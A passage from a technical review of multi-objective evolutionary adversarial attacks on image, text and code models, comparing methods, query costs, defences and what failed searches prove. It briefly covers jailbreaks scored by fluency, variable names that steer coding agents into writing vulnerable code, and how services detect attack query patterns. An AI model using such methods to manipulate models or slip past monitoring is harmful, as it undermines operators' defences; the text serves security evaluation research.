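When the model returns only a label, HydraText sets the first objective to the number of replaced words for a failure and to infinity for a success. A failure with three replacements then scores better than one with two on the first objective and worse on the second, so neither dominates. The search keeps one failure for each number of replacements and changes them at random. A success with five replacements, for example, dominates every failure with five or more, so the search then concentrates on fewer replacements.

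The test covered 44,237 instances across 15 model-dataset pairs, so a text used against three models counts three times. The datasets contain film reviews, news items and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model must judge. Attacks that replaced more than 25% of the words counted as failures. The table compares HydraText with a leading rival attack in each setting, with the language model BERT as the target.

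| Texts | Model returns | Attack | Success | Words replaced | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | scores | HydraText | 86.12% | 10.79% | 272 |
| Short reviews | scores | Particle swarm | 84.59% | 11.21% | 502 |
| Short reviews | label | HydraText | 93.88% | 9.06% | 955 |
| Short reviews | label | Genetic algorithm | 89.06% | 10.56% | 544 |
| News | scores | HydraText | 75.04% | 11.72% | 1,357 |
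| News | scores | Particle swarm | 66.38% | 13.56% | 5,126 |
| News | label | HydraText | 96.32% | 8.69% | 3,804 |
| News | label | Genetic algorithm | 91.32% | 11.87% | 3,425 |

With access to scores, HydraText had the highest success rate in 9 of the 15 pairs and replaced the fewest words in 14. It was more successful with labels alone, even though a label carries less information, probably because Liu and colleagues used a different dictionary of allowed replacements in each setting. The choice of dictionary may matter more than access to scores.

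Five film fans then judged altered reviews. A review counted as valid if most of the fans gave it its original label, positive or negative. They also rated how human the writing seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Valid | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| HydraText | 77.78% | 3.59 |
| Particle swarm | 66.67% | 3.18 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.96% | 2.96 |

More than a fifth of HydraText's apparent successes were not clearly errors by the model. If the same share applied to all its successful score-based attacks on short reviews, the success rate would fall from 86% to about 67%. Some of the original reviews may already have been ambiguous, but the study gives no figure for unaltered reviews.

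The size of the human study is also unclear. Liu and colleagues mention 400 examples, but all three validity figures are multiples of 1/27, which is not possible with 400 examples. If people judged only 27 reviews per attack, HydraText beat the particle swarm by three reviews.

Training BERT on HydraText's examples made it slightly harder to attack. Liu and colleagues attacked 8% of the training texts, added the results to the training data and retrained the model. HydraText's success rate fell from 100% to 96.12% on long film reviews and from 86.12% to 82.50% on short ones. The share of words that successful attacks had to replace in the long reviews improved more clearly, rising from 3.74% to 5.88%.

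### NSGA-II on models of code

Zhou and colleagues use NSGA-II to attack models that read code. Their attack, MOAA, minimises the model's confidence in the right answer, the distance in meaning from the original, and the share of the code that changes. CodeT5, a language model for code, helps generate changes that fit the surrounding program. The table compares MOAA with ALERT, a single-objective attack, when the models under attack are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. A lower distance is better.

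| Task | Model | ALERT: success | MOAA: success | ALERT: distance | MOAA: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find defects | CodeBERT | 51.60% | 52.61% | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Find defects | GraphCodeBERT | 70.48% | 92.70% | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| Find defects | CodeT5 | 62.97% | 75.54% | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Find duplicates | CodeBERT | 28.91% | 27.47% | 1.52 | 3.27 |
| Find duplicates | GraphCodeBERT | 7.77% | 25.48% | 2.15 | 3.58 |
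| Find duplicates | CodeT5 | 21.48% | 20.61% | 1.38 | 3.05 |
| Identify the author | CodeBERT | 41.68% | 55.65% | 1.63 | 1.37 |

MOAA often has a higher success rate, but in six of these seven cases its examples are further from the original meaning. Zhou and colleagues explain that their averages cover a whole set of trade-offs, including extreme ones. They also compare the lowest value of each measure in the set with the rival algorithms' results, and MOAA does much better on that comparison. However, the lowest values may come from different candidates, so there may be no single attack with all of them. The success rates are also hard to compare, because Zhou and colleagues define them as a share of all the examples an algorithm generates, and MOAA generates a set for each program.

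MOAA also attacks models that translate or summarise code. An attack on these models succeeds if the output's overlap with a reference answer falls below half its original level. A correct summary in different words could therefore count as a successful attack.

Pareto search is still used for testing, for instance in TESTNAV, which has text and code benchmarks. Other recent attacks on code models use different methods. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation to learn from failed attempts which changes to try next. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) combines structural changes with renaming and picks replacements mostly by immediate gain.

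Renaming variables without changing a program's behaviour can also affect the code that an AI agent writes next. In *NameTrap* (2026), deliberately chosen variable names steered six coding agents towards security vulnerabilities in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

### Fluent answers can be useless or wrong

For large language models, *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs attack success with the fluency of the model's response, measured by perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and more predictable text scores lower. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

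A predictable text can be false or useless. "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level" is as fluent as the correct sentence with 100 °C, and vague advice and endless repetition are easy to predict. But a correct table of measurements can have a high perplexity because its numbers are hard to guess.

Perplexity may not match people's judgments of how natural a text is. In Liu and colleagues' tests on short reviews, the genetic algorithm's altered texts had a lower perplexity than the particle swarm's (433 against 574), but human judges found the particle swarm's texts more natural and more often valid.

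A front of attack success against perplexity therefore doesn't show how much useful content the successful responses contain. Testers who treat fluency as usefulness may overestimate the danger of fluent responses that are wrong or empty, and underestimate the danger of clumsy ones that are correct. To judge correctness, they need a check suited to the task, such as running the program or asking an expert to assess the answer.

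## Attacking a deployed service: queries, hidden scores and monitoring

Researchers can query their own copy of a model as often as they like, read all its scores and expect the same input to give the same output. A company that sells access to a model may charge for each query, hide the scores, resize or compress inputs, update the model without notice and look for signs of an attack.

Few studies involve a live service. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, tried label-only attacks on a commercial image analysis service. *HAPI* (2022) contains 1,761,417 predictions by services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, but the predictions did not come from attacks. Suzuki and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Williams and Li all attacked models they ran themselves. Benchmarks that compare black-box attacks also use models run by the researchers, and at most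 imitate a service by capping queries or hiding scores.

### What queries cost

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, lists rate limits, fees and the risk of raising suspicion as reasons an attacker may be limited to few queries. Suppose a service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and answers ten a second. The evolutionary attacks described earlier use between 1,000 and 250,000 queries per image, so one image would cost between $1 and $250 and take between two minutes and seven hours. A rate limit also removes one advantage of a large population, because the attacker can no longer evaluate a whole generation at once.

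Other black-box methods can need far fewer queries. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) compared several methods that all optimise a single score within a fixed limit on how much the input may change. In consensus-based optimisation, each candidate takes a random step and moves towards an average of the population that gives better candidates more weight. A natural evolution strategy (NES) samples changes around one current solution and moves in the direction that scored best. CMA adapts the shape of its random steps to earlier results. The Square Attack tries random coloured squares on a single candidate and keeps those that improve the score.

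The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with averages for successful attacks only. Roith and colleagues took the CMA figures from another paper.

| Method | Kind of change | Failed attacks | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | coarse noise | 1.6% | 1,388 |
| CMA | coarse noise | 0.8% | 630 |
| Consensus-based | coarse noise | 1.5% | 417 |
| Consensus-based | random squares | 1.2% | 227 |
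| Square Attack | random squares | 0.3% | 197 |

A search without a population gave the best result. Switching from noise to square patches also nearly halved the queries needed for consensus-based optimisation, because image networks of this type are especially sensitive to such patches. Designers of evolutionary attacks may therefore gain as much from improving the mutation as from improving the selection rule.

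The ranking changed for targeted attacks with coarse noise, so an algorithm that does well on easy attacks can be a poor choice for hard ones. On the same model, consensus-based optimisation needed an average of 14,478 queries, NES 10,164 and CMA 6,662.

Averaging queries over only the successful attacks can also be misleading. In one-pixel attacks on Inception-v3, a simple random search needed only 32 queries on average and differential evolution needed 1,367. But the random search succeeded on 4.3% of images and differential evolution on 7.1%, so the random search's average covers only the easiest images. If every failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the averages become 9,571 and 9,378, which reverses the order. *STROKE* (2026) counts failures this way, but the average then depends on the query limit. An attack that succeeds on 90% of images after 500 queries on average, and never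 on the rest, averages 950 queries with a limit of 5,000 and 1,450 with a limit of 10,000.

Using substitute models reduces the number of queries the most. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks, and the best score-based attack and the best label-only attack both used a substitute model. Suya and colleagues built a simple hybrid that first attacks four substitute models and runs the Square Attack only on images for which this fails. The hybrid needed 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack alone, and both succeeded every time. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that its attack, which is trained beforehand, averaged about 60 queries and succeeded 64% of the time in targeted attacks on one model.

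Such savings depend on having suitable models or data. Suya and colleagues point out that real attackers can often collect somewhat similar data but are unlikely to have data like the target's private training set. A multi-objective search could also start from images that fool a substitute model, but the substitute would then account for much of any low query count.

Query counts don't measure output quality, which is the main reason to use a multi-objective attack. Williams and Li's SA-MOO always uses its whole query budget because it keeps shrinking the change after its first success, so its 5,000 queries on an ImageNet photograph are not comparable with the Square Attack's 197. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also needs more queries than several rivals but reports higher success rates and better SSIM and LPIPS scores. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of queries and then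 compare both success and the size of the change. The query comparisons by Roith and colleagues and by Suya and colleagues include no Pareto search, so they don't show how NSGA-II would rank.

### When the service hides its scores

If the service returns only labels, the success objective has just two values, because each candidate either fools the model or fails. This removes the search's guidance towards success and also shrinks the Pareto front. The seven candidates from the NSGA-II example show this, with the number of changed pixels as the second objective. A, B, C and F all fail, so they tie on success, and A, the unaltered photograph, dominates the other three because it has no changed pixels. D, E and G all fool the model, and D dominates the other two because it changes the fewest pixels. The front shrinks from five candidates to two, A and D.

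Before the first success, the front consists of A alone. NSGA-II fills the remaining places with the failed candidates that have the fewest changed pixels, which pulls the population back towards the original photograph. C ranks below B, even though only C is close to fooling the model.

Label-only attacks usually avoid this problem, as Zheng and colleagues describe, by starting with an image that the model already gets wrong and moving it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. The size of the change then guides the search, and the label only determines which candidates are acceptable. Attack-first ordering works the same way once it has a successful candidate, so it suits this setting better than ordinary dominance.

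The approach still needs many queries. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded nearly every time.

Many services fall between these extremes and return scores for only the most likely classes. Clarifai, for example, returns at most 200. For an untargeted attack, the top two scores give the exact margin until the label flips. A targeted attack is much harder, because the target's score stays hidden until the target class enters the list. If "gibbon" is the 800th most likely label for the panda photograph, a search can raise its score a lot before the attacker sees any progress.

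Suya and colleagues found only one existing attack designed for partial scores. They adapted the Square Attack to a service that returns only the top score, and their version clearly beat the existing attack. But a label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly did better than both. This points to a weakness in current methods, since seeing the score can't make the attacker's problem harder.

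Rounded scores cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a parent has a margin of 0.604 and 30 changed pixels, and its child has a margin of 0.601 and 31 changed pixels. Neither dominates the other, but if the service rounds to two decimals, both margins become 0.60 and the parent dominates the child. Several such steps together would have changed the rounded score, but the search may discard each one before it can build on it.

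### When the answers vary

Some defences deliberately vary a model's answers. Random logit scaling, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) cites among earlier defences, multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 62% with a factor of 0.5 and 88% with a factor of 2. The label stays the same, but an attacker who compares two images can no longer tell whether a difference in probability comes from the images or from the factor.

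Selection makes this worse because it favours candidates with lucky readings, and the effect grows with population size. Suppose every candidate has a true margin of 0.10 and the readings are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest reading will average about 0.01 among 20 candidates, −0.03 among 100 and −0.05 among 500. Averaging four readings per candidate halves the standard deviation and raises the lowest of 100 to about 0.04, but it uses four times as many queries.

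A lucky reading can also remove a better candidate. In the NSGA-II example, F has a true margin of 0.15 and changes 60 pixels. If one noisy reading puts its margin at −0.06, F appears to dominate D, which does fool the model but changes 90 pixels. A separate store of undominated candidates would then delete D permanently. When answers vary, an attacker therefore needs to query a candidate again before letting it replace a proven one.

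NSGA-II tolerates some noise because it keeps dominated candidates while there is room. In *Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise*, Dang, Opris and colleagues (2023) studied a test problem in which each reading has a fixed chance of making a candidate look better than every correctly measured one. If that chance is below one half, NSGA-II with a large enough population still covers the front efficiently. Slightly above one half, NSGA-II without crossover takes exponential time. A simpler algorithm that deletes dominated candidates immediately takes exponential time at any constant chance, however small.

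The threshold depends on how many candidates can survive each generation. With a population of 100, NSGA-II selects 100 survivors from a pool of 200. If 40% of the readings are falsely good, about 80 candidates survive because of those readings, leaving about 20 places for the best of the others. At 60%, about 120 falsely good candidates compete for the 100 places, and no correctly measured candidate survives. The effect is less extreme in real attacks, because noise affects only the margin and the attacker can calculate the size of the change exactly.

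Measuring every candidate again in each generation can make a search less tolerant of noise. In *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise*, Dinot, Doerr and colleagues (2023) prove that a simple Pareto algorithm on OneMinMax with *n* bits can cope with an error rate of the order of 1/*n* if it keeps each candidate's first reading, but only roughly 1/*n*² if it takes new readings each time. A new reading that replaces the old one is no more accurate, and it gives a good candidate another chance to be discarded by mistake. Averaging repeated readings partly cancels the errors. Dinot and colleagues note that this can help, but the user has to know that there is noise and roughly how strong it is.

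### SA-MOO against a random-noise defence

Williams and Li tested SA-MOO against RND, a defence that adds random noise to each query before the model classifies it. The attacks were untargeted, with 5,000 queries per ImageNet photograph and access to the scores. The table compares SA-MOO's attack-first rule with ordinary dominance in the same algorithm.

| Model | Noise defence | Attack-first: success | Attack-first: average *l*₂ | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: average *l*₂ |
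|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | no | 98.24% | 40.51 | 98.20% | 68.48 |
| MobileNet | yes | 98.33% | 91.26 | 98.25% | 91.59 |
| ResNet | no | 97.58% | 38.93 | 86.27% | 68.39 |
| ResNet | yes | 97.22% | 95.72 | 96.92% | 97.32 |

On MobileNet, the defence left SA-MOO's success rate unchanged but more than doubled the average size of its perturbations. Reporting only success rates would therefore have missed the loss of quality. The defence also removed nearly all of the attack-first rule's advantage over ordinary dominance. One likely reason is that noisy scores delay SA-MOO's first success, which leaves fewer queries for shrinking the perturbation.

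The exact increase in size is uncertain because the reported *l*₂ of 40.51 seems too large. SA-MOO changes 113 pixels on average on the undefended MobileNet, and since colour values run from 0 to 1, that gives an *l*₂ of at most about 18. If the paper reports squared sizes, the true increase is about 50% instead of 125%.

With ordinary dominance on ResNet, the success rate rose by more than ten percentage points when the defence was on. The noise may itself have caused some of the errors. If a candidate fools the model on only 5% of queries, a search that evaluates 100 such candidates has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Counting a single wrong answer as a success would therefore overstate the success rate. Querying the final image many times and reporting how often it fools the model is more informative.

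### Altered inputs and updated models

Many services shrink or compress an image before the model classifies it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that adding one such step made leading attacks up to seven times less effective. Most of these steps make the system insensitive to some changes in the input. For example, if a service keeps only every fourth pixel in each direction, 15 out of 16 single-pixel mutations have no effect. If one mutation in 50 would otherwise have helped, only one in 800 does. A Pareto search discards the useless mutations because they increase the size of the perturbation without lowering the margin, but testing each one still uses a query.

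Preprocessing can weaken an attack even more if the attacker did not include it when preparing the attack. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on two models that find the right place to click on a screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut untargeted success from 75.07% to below 21% on one model and from 72.93% to below 17% on the other. Compression also reduced the first model's accuracy on screens that had not been attacked, from 84.20% to 79.25%.

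These attacks did not account for the preprocessing. A search that queries a live service evaluates every candidate through the service's own preprocessing, so the candidates it keeps already work after that step. Preprocessing mainly affects such a search by increasing the number of queries it needs, as Sitawarin and colleagues describe.

Model updates make old scores unreliable. *HAPI* shows that the performance of commercial services changed substantially between 2020 and 2022, and that several became less accurate on particular benchmarks. Suppose an update during a search raises D's margin from −0.05 to 0.10, so that D no longer works. If the search keeps the old score, D holds its place and new candidates with correct scores lose to it. Measuring a population of 50 again takes 50 queries, fewer than the search would waste by continuing from false scores. An update can also make a finished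 front obsolete, so testers need to record when they took each measurement.

### What a defender can monitor

A population search sends thousands of slightly different copies of one photograph, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can look for this pattern even if each query seems harmless. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) cites several methods that examine queries together, including stateful detection, which compares new queries with earlier ones, and a 2025 method that analyses how queries change from one to the next.

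It is hard to flag attackers for sending similar queries without also flagging honest users. Frames from a video are nearly identical, and a photographer may upload many versions of the same picture. If a service receives a million honest queries a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, its staff must handle 1,000 false alarms a day. Keeping past queries for comparison also takes storage and raises privacy concerns. A service may therefore respond to a first alarm with a slower reply or an extra check rather than close the account.

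Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's efficiency against systems that filter out harmful content, because queries flagged as bad trigger further security checks. Such a filter would flag many of the failed candidates on a Pareto search's front, so the search could attract attention long before it found a full set of trade-offs.

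Monitoring doesn't help if the operator never receives the queries. In *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models*, Shumilin (2025) considers detectors that run on a user's own phone or camera. An attacker may see only the labels, but may also be able to extract the model, which would give full access to its scores and gradients.

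## What such a search can and cannot show about security

The results of a multi-objective attack depend on both the model and the search, and an evaluator needs to know how much each contributes. A successful attack is solid evidence that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too short, too weak or badly suited to the model.

### Why the evidence runs one way

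Suppose a search alters 16 pixels of a photograph and the model gives the wrong label. If people still give the photograph its original label and the model makes the same mistake when queried again, the search has shown that the model has a weakness, whatever later searches find.

The attack doesn't show that 16 is the smallest number of pixels that would work. Write *d*\*(*x*) for the smallest change that fools the model on input *x*, and *d*(*x*) for the smallest successful change that the search found. The attack found is one of all the possible attacks, so

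*d*\*(*x*) ≤ *d*(*x*).

The same holds for a whole front. Every point on the front the search finds belongs to a real candidate, so the true Pareto front is at least as good everywhere and may be much better. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that attacks find upper bounds on the smallest harmful change but cannot prove that these bounds are tight.

If the search finds no successful attack, *d*(*x*) is infinite and the inequality is true whatever *d*\*(*x*) is. The model may be robust on that input, or there may be a two-pixel attack that the search never tried.

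A failed search is some evidence of robustness, but how strong depends on how often the search finds attacks that exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a photograph has a successful attack within the limit. If the search would find such an attack 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 44%.

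The evaluator rarely knows this detection rate, but can estimate it by running the search on images that another attack has already broken. If the search breaks 60 out of 100 such images within the same limit, its detection rate on them is 60%. The rate is probably lower on images that the other attack could not break. Repeating the search helps less than it seems to, because a defence that causes one run to miss a successful attack can cause every run to miss it.

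### Undoing unnecessary changes

In their comparison of five algorithms at Delft University of Technology, Bartlett and colleagues directly tested how close the attacks they found were to the smallest possible ones. After each search, they took a successful attack and tried to undo parts of it. Their procedure picks a changed pixel at random and moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%. If the model's label becomes correct again, the procedure cancels the last step and tries another pixel. It removes a pixel from the attack once the colour is fully restored, and stops after 30 failed attempts in a row.

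The table gives the results for the photograph of a spaniel. Colour difference is the total difference from the original over all pixels and colours.

| Algorithm | Pixels before | Pixels after | Colour difference before | Colour difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 |
| Single-objective | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 |
| NSGA-III | 20 | 5 | 4,875 | 1,268 |
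| AGE-MOEA | 48 | 9 | 12,884 | 2,692 |

For NSGA-II, the paper's text reports reductions of 42.86% in colour difference and 40% in pixels, but its table implies about 88% for both. The table is more reliable because it lists the underlying values.

All five searches had missed much smaller attacks. The smallest successful attack on NSGA-II's front changed 16 pixels, so every candidate there with two pixels or fewer failed to fool the model. The two-pixel attack does fool it, so none of those candidates dominates it and the found front was incomplete. Bartlett and colleagues also rewarded confidence in the wrong label, so the 16-pixel attack could still be on the Pareto front if it makes the model more confident in that label than the two-pixel attack does. They don't report the confidence after the reversal. For an attacker who only needs a wrong label, the two-pixel attack is better.

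The searches had an operator for removing changes, but it deleted only one pixel at a time. A line of descent could therefore lose at most 20 pixels in the 20 generations left after the first success, far fewer than the 6,095 that MOEA/D had to remove.

The reversal procedure can also get stuck. If all five searches attacked the same model, the attacks that ended with 3, 5 and 9 pixels still changed more pixels than necessary, because two were enough. Nothing shows that two is the minimum, either. Checking every possible one-pixel change would take about 840 billion queries, since the photograph has 50,176 pixels and each can be any of 16.8 million colours.

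Table values for one photograph can't show how large the reduction usually is, although Bartlett and colleagues report that reversal worked for all five algorithms. Reversal also requires extra queries. MOEA/D's attack needed 7,739 repetitions of the procedure and NSGA-II's needed 47.

### A search with a known Pareto front

The Pareto front in the spaniel experiment is unknown. TESTNAV, published by Arif and colleagues in August 2026, avoids this problem because its 1,296 combinations of corruption levels are few enough to test completely. Its image benchmark uses speckle noise, blur, brightness changes and coarser pixels. Of the other three benchmarks, one uses corrupted pairs of questions that a model must judge to be equivalent or not, and two use corrupted programming tasks.

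Arif and colleagues tested every setting on the whole benchmark and computed the exact Pareto front of lost performance against likeness to the original. They then compared NSGA-II with three simpler searches:

- Random search tries all settings in random order.
- Greedy search moves to the best neighbouring setting until none is better, then restarts elsewhere.
- A genetic algorithm uses the same crossover and mutation as NSGA-II but ranks each setting by the lower of its two objective values.

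The table gives the share of the front found, averaged over every number of settings tested from 1 to 1,296. Random search scores about 0.5 because, on average, it finds half the front after testing half the settings. KID compares the altered images as a group with the originals, chrF counts shared runs of characters, and BERT-F1 uses a neural network to compare texts.

| Benchmark | Likeness measure | NSGA-II | Greedy | Genetic algorithm | Random |
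|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images | KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Questions | chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Questions | BERT-F1 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code | chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code | BERT-F1 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP code | chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
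| MBPP code | BERT-F1 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

NSGA-II always beat random search but came first in only three of the eight cases. Its clearest wins were on images. Arif and colleagues conclude that Pareto search helps when the front is broad. This fits the image results, but greedy search did better on MBPP with BERT-F1, which had the broadest front, with 30 points.

The headline result, that NSGA-II found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the other searches, excludes searches that never found it. NSGA-II had to test 35.8% to 89.3% of the settings, or about 464 to 1,157. A search in random order would have to test 92% to 97% on average to find every point of fronts this size, so in the worst case NSGA-II saved little.

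Even a very large budget did not guarantee a complete front. On images, NSGA-II made five times as many proposals as there were settings, but over ten runs it found an average of 99.3% of the 27 front points, missing two points in total.

A search that maximised only the damage to the model scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random search. A search that maximised only likeness to the original scored between 0.612 and 0.771. Surprisingly, the top of that range is higher than any of NSGA-II's scores, so on at least one benchmark a search that ignored the model's errors found the front faster than NSGA-II did. This is probably because many of the points on the front are mild corruptions.

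The Pareto front also depends on the quality measure. For images, the SSIM and KID fronts both have 27 points, but 21 of the SSIM points use only one or two corruptions, compared with 11 of the KID points. So a complete front for one measure can omit trade-offs that matter under another.

The share of settings that must be tested, which ranged from 35.8% to 89.3%, would probably fall as the space grew, but results from a single size of space cannot show how fast. With ten corruptions instead of four, there would be about 60 million settings, and testing even 35.8% of them would mean running the whole benchmark 22 million times. For an image with thousands of colour values, any practical search covers almost none of the possibilities. Its success then depends on whether small improvements lead towards the best attacks, which TESTNAV does not test.

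TESTNAV also applies the same corruption setting to every image, whereas an attacker can choose a different change for each one. A model that performs well under blur and noise may still fail when an attacker chooses how to alter each pixel.

### From single images to a robustness curve

An evaluator can draw a robustness curve, which uses the smallest successful change for each image to plot the attack's success rate at each limit on the size of the change. The curve would describe the model as a whole better than hundreds of separate fronts. For example, if the smallest successful changes for four images are 3, 8, 8 and 20 pixels, and the search fails on a fifth image, the success rate is 20% at a limit of 3 pixels, 60% at 8 and 80% at 20.

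| Limit on changed pixels | Images fooled | Share fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The fifth image stays in the total at every limit. Images that the model gets wrong without alteration count as a change of zero.

A better search can raise the curve but never lower it. The average size of the successful changes, however, can make a better search look worse. In the example, that average is 9.75 pixels, but it would rise to 19.8 if a better search also succeeded on the fifth image by changing 60 pixels.

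Combining the results of several searches gives a stronger curve than choosing the best single search. Suppose a second search succeeds on the same four images with 6, 5, 12 and 15 changed pixels and also fails on the fifth. With a limit of 5 changed pixels, each search alone succeeds on one image. Taking the smaller change for each image gives 3, 5, 8 and 15, so together they succeed on two.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale with AttackBench, a benchmark of 102 attacks run on nine networks under a common limit on model evaluations. Each attack's curve shows the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower curve means a stronger attack. For each network, the benchmark combines all the attacks into one best-known curve and scores each attack by the area between its own curve and the combined one. An attack that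 matches the combined curve everywhere scores 100%.

A score of 100% means that no attack in the collection did better, but an attack outside the collection still might. The original paper, *AttackBench* (2024), covers only attacks that use gradients and leaves the others to future work, so its ranking does not show where NSGA-II, which does not use gradients, would stand.

### Searching over combinations of known attacks

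Some researchers use evolutionary search to choose among existing attacks instead of altering the image directly. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) built sequences in which each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. The search chooses the attacks, their order, their strength and their number of steps. Each position has seven options, including doing nothing, and eight levels each for strength and steps, so a sequence of three positions has about 90 million possible versions.

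Mao and colleagues call their search multi-objective, but their formula adds its two goals into one score. The goals are to fool the model and to use few gradient computations, so the search does not trade attack success against image quality.

On a model trained on adversarial examples, the sequence found by NSGA-II left 49.18% of test images correctly classified, compared with 52.09% for the best of 100 random sequences. However, NSGA-II ran for three days on one graphics processor, while random search ran for eight hours. A fair test would have given both the same time. The NSGA-II sequence also beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, by only 0.07 percentage points, or seven images out of 10,000. Its larger advantage was that it used 800 gradient computations instead of 4,850.

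Another experiment shows the risk of testing attacks one at a time. Two defended models that distinguish birds from bicycles classified nearly every image correctly under each of several single attacks. When the search combined those attacks, accuracy fell to about zero. The sequence it chose applied fog twice at full strength and then added noise. People would need to check that they can still recognise the object through that much fog, and the main paper describes no such check.

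Two later papers allow a comparison of searches with AutoAttack on the same defences. In *A3D*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) searched for attack sequences with random search, NSGA-II and differential evolution. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022), the same team tested AutoAttack and one of its strongest parts, the gradient attack APGD. The table gives the percentage of 500 CIFAR-10 images that each model still classified correctly under attack. The limits on the change to each image were almost identical, at about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

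| Defence | APGD | Random search | NSGA-II | Differential evolution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| TRADES | 53.8 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| MART | 62.0 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Feature Scatter | 62.8 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Interpolation | 70.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 36.6 | 35.4 |

NSGA-II beat random search on four of these five defences and lost on Feature Scatter. Most of the wins were by only a few images, and NSGA-II used about 16 times as much search time. The paper therefore gives NSGA-II too much credit when it attributes the lower accuracy to the algorithm's effectiveness.

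The last row shows how badly a search can overestimate security. An evaluator who used only NSGA-II would have reported that the Interpolation defence protects 65.8% of images, but AutoAttack shows that the true figure is at most 35.4%. Checking the result against random search or APGD would not have revealed the error, because both came within five percentage points of NSGA-II, and only differential evolution and AutoAttack exposed the weakness.

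This comparison is somewhat unfair to NSGA-II, which also optimized for speed. Its sequence took 208 seconds to run on that model, compared with 810 for differential evolution. All the searches were short, with 20 candidates and five generations for both evolutionary methods, and they used a different model from the one in the last row. In their second paper, Sun and colleagues added a local search to NSGA-II and searched on each defended model separately. This version matched AutoAttack's 35.4% in about 16 minutes instead of 82, excluding search time.

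AutoAttack can miss attacks too. On a defence called Regularization, APGD left 54.8% of images correctly classified, AutoAttack left 6% and the improved search left 1.8%. Under an *l*₂ limit, AutoAttack was stronger than the search, leaving 20.6% compared with 23.4%. The best available estimate of a defence's accuracy under attack is the lowest accuracy that any valid attack achieves.

### When gradients help

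An evaluator with full access to a model should normally run strong gradient attacks before drawing conclusions from an evolutionary search. Cinà and colleagues list σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent performers. σ-zero is designed to change as few input values as possible, so it is a natural comparison for a search that minimises the number of changed pixels.

Gradients are less reliable when a few pixels change by a large amount. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a grey pixel with pure red is not tiny. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a condition under which the prediction is safe. Let Φ be the predicted fall in the margin from changing one pixel, *C* the number of colour channels, and λ a limit on how fast the gradient can change as that pixel's colour changes. The margin is certain to fall if

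Φ > λ*C*/2.

For a colour image with λ at 0.02, the threshold is 0.03. A predicted fall of 0.05 in the margin guarantees progress, but with a predicted fall of 0.02 the margin might rise. If no pixel's predicted fall exceeds the threshold, the gradient cannot guarantee progress, although a useful change may exist.

Sparse-RS, the random search mentioned earlier, avoids this problem because it tests each pixel swap on the model and keeps only those that improve the result. The 2026 paper combines the two ideas, as its title suggests, using the gradient to propose changes and the measured result to decide which to accept. An evolutionary search could also do this if the evaluator has access to gradients. An evaluator without access can still run the search, but a failure to find an attack is then weaker evidence of security because an attacker may later obtain the model's weights.

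### Certified bounds

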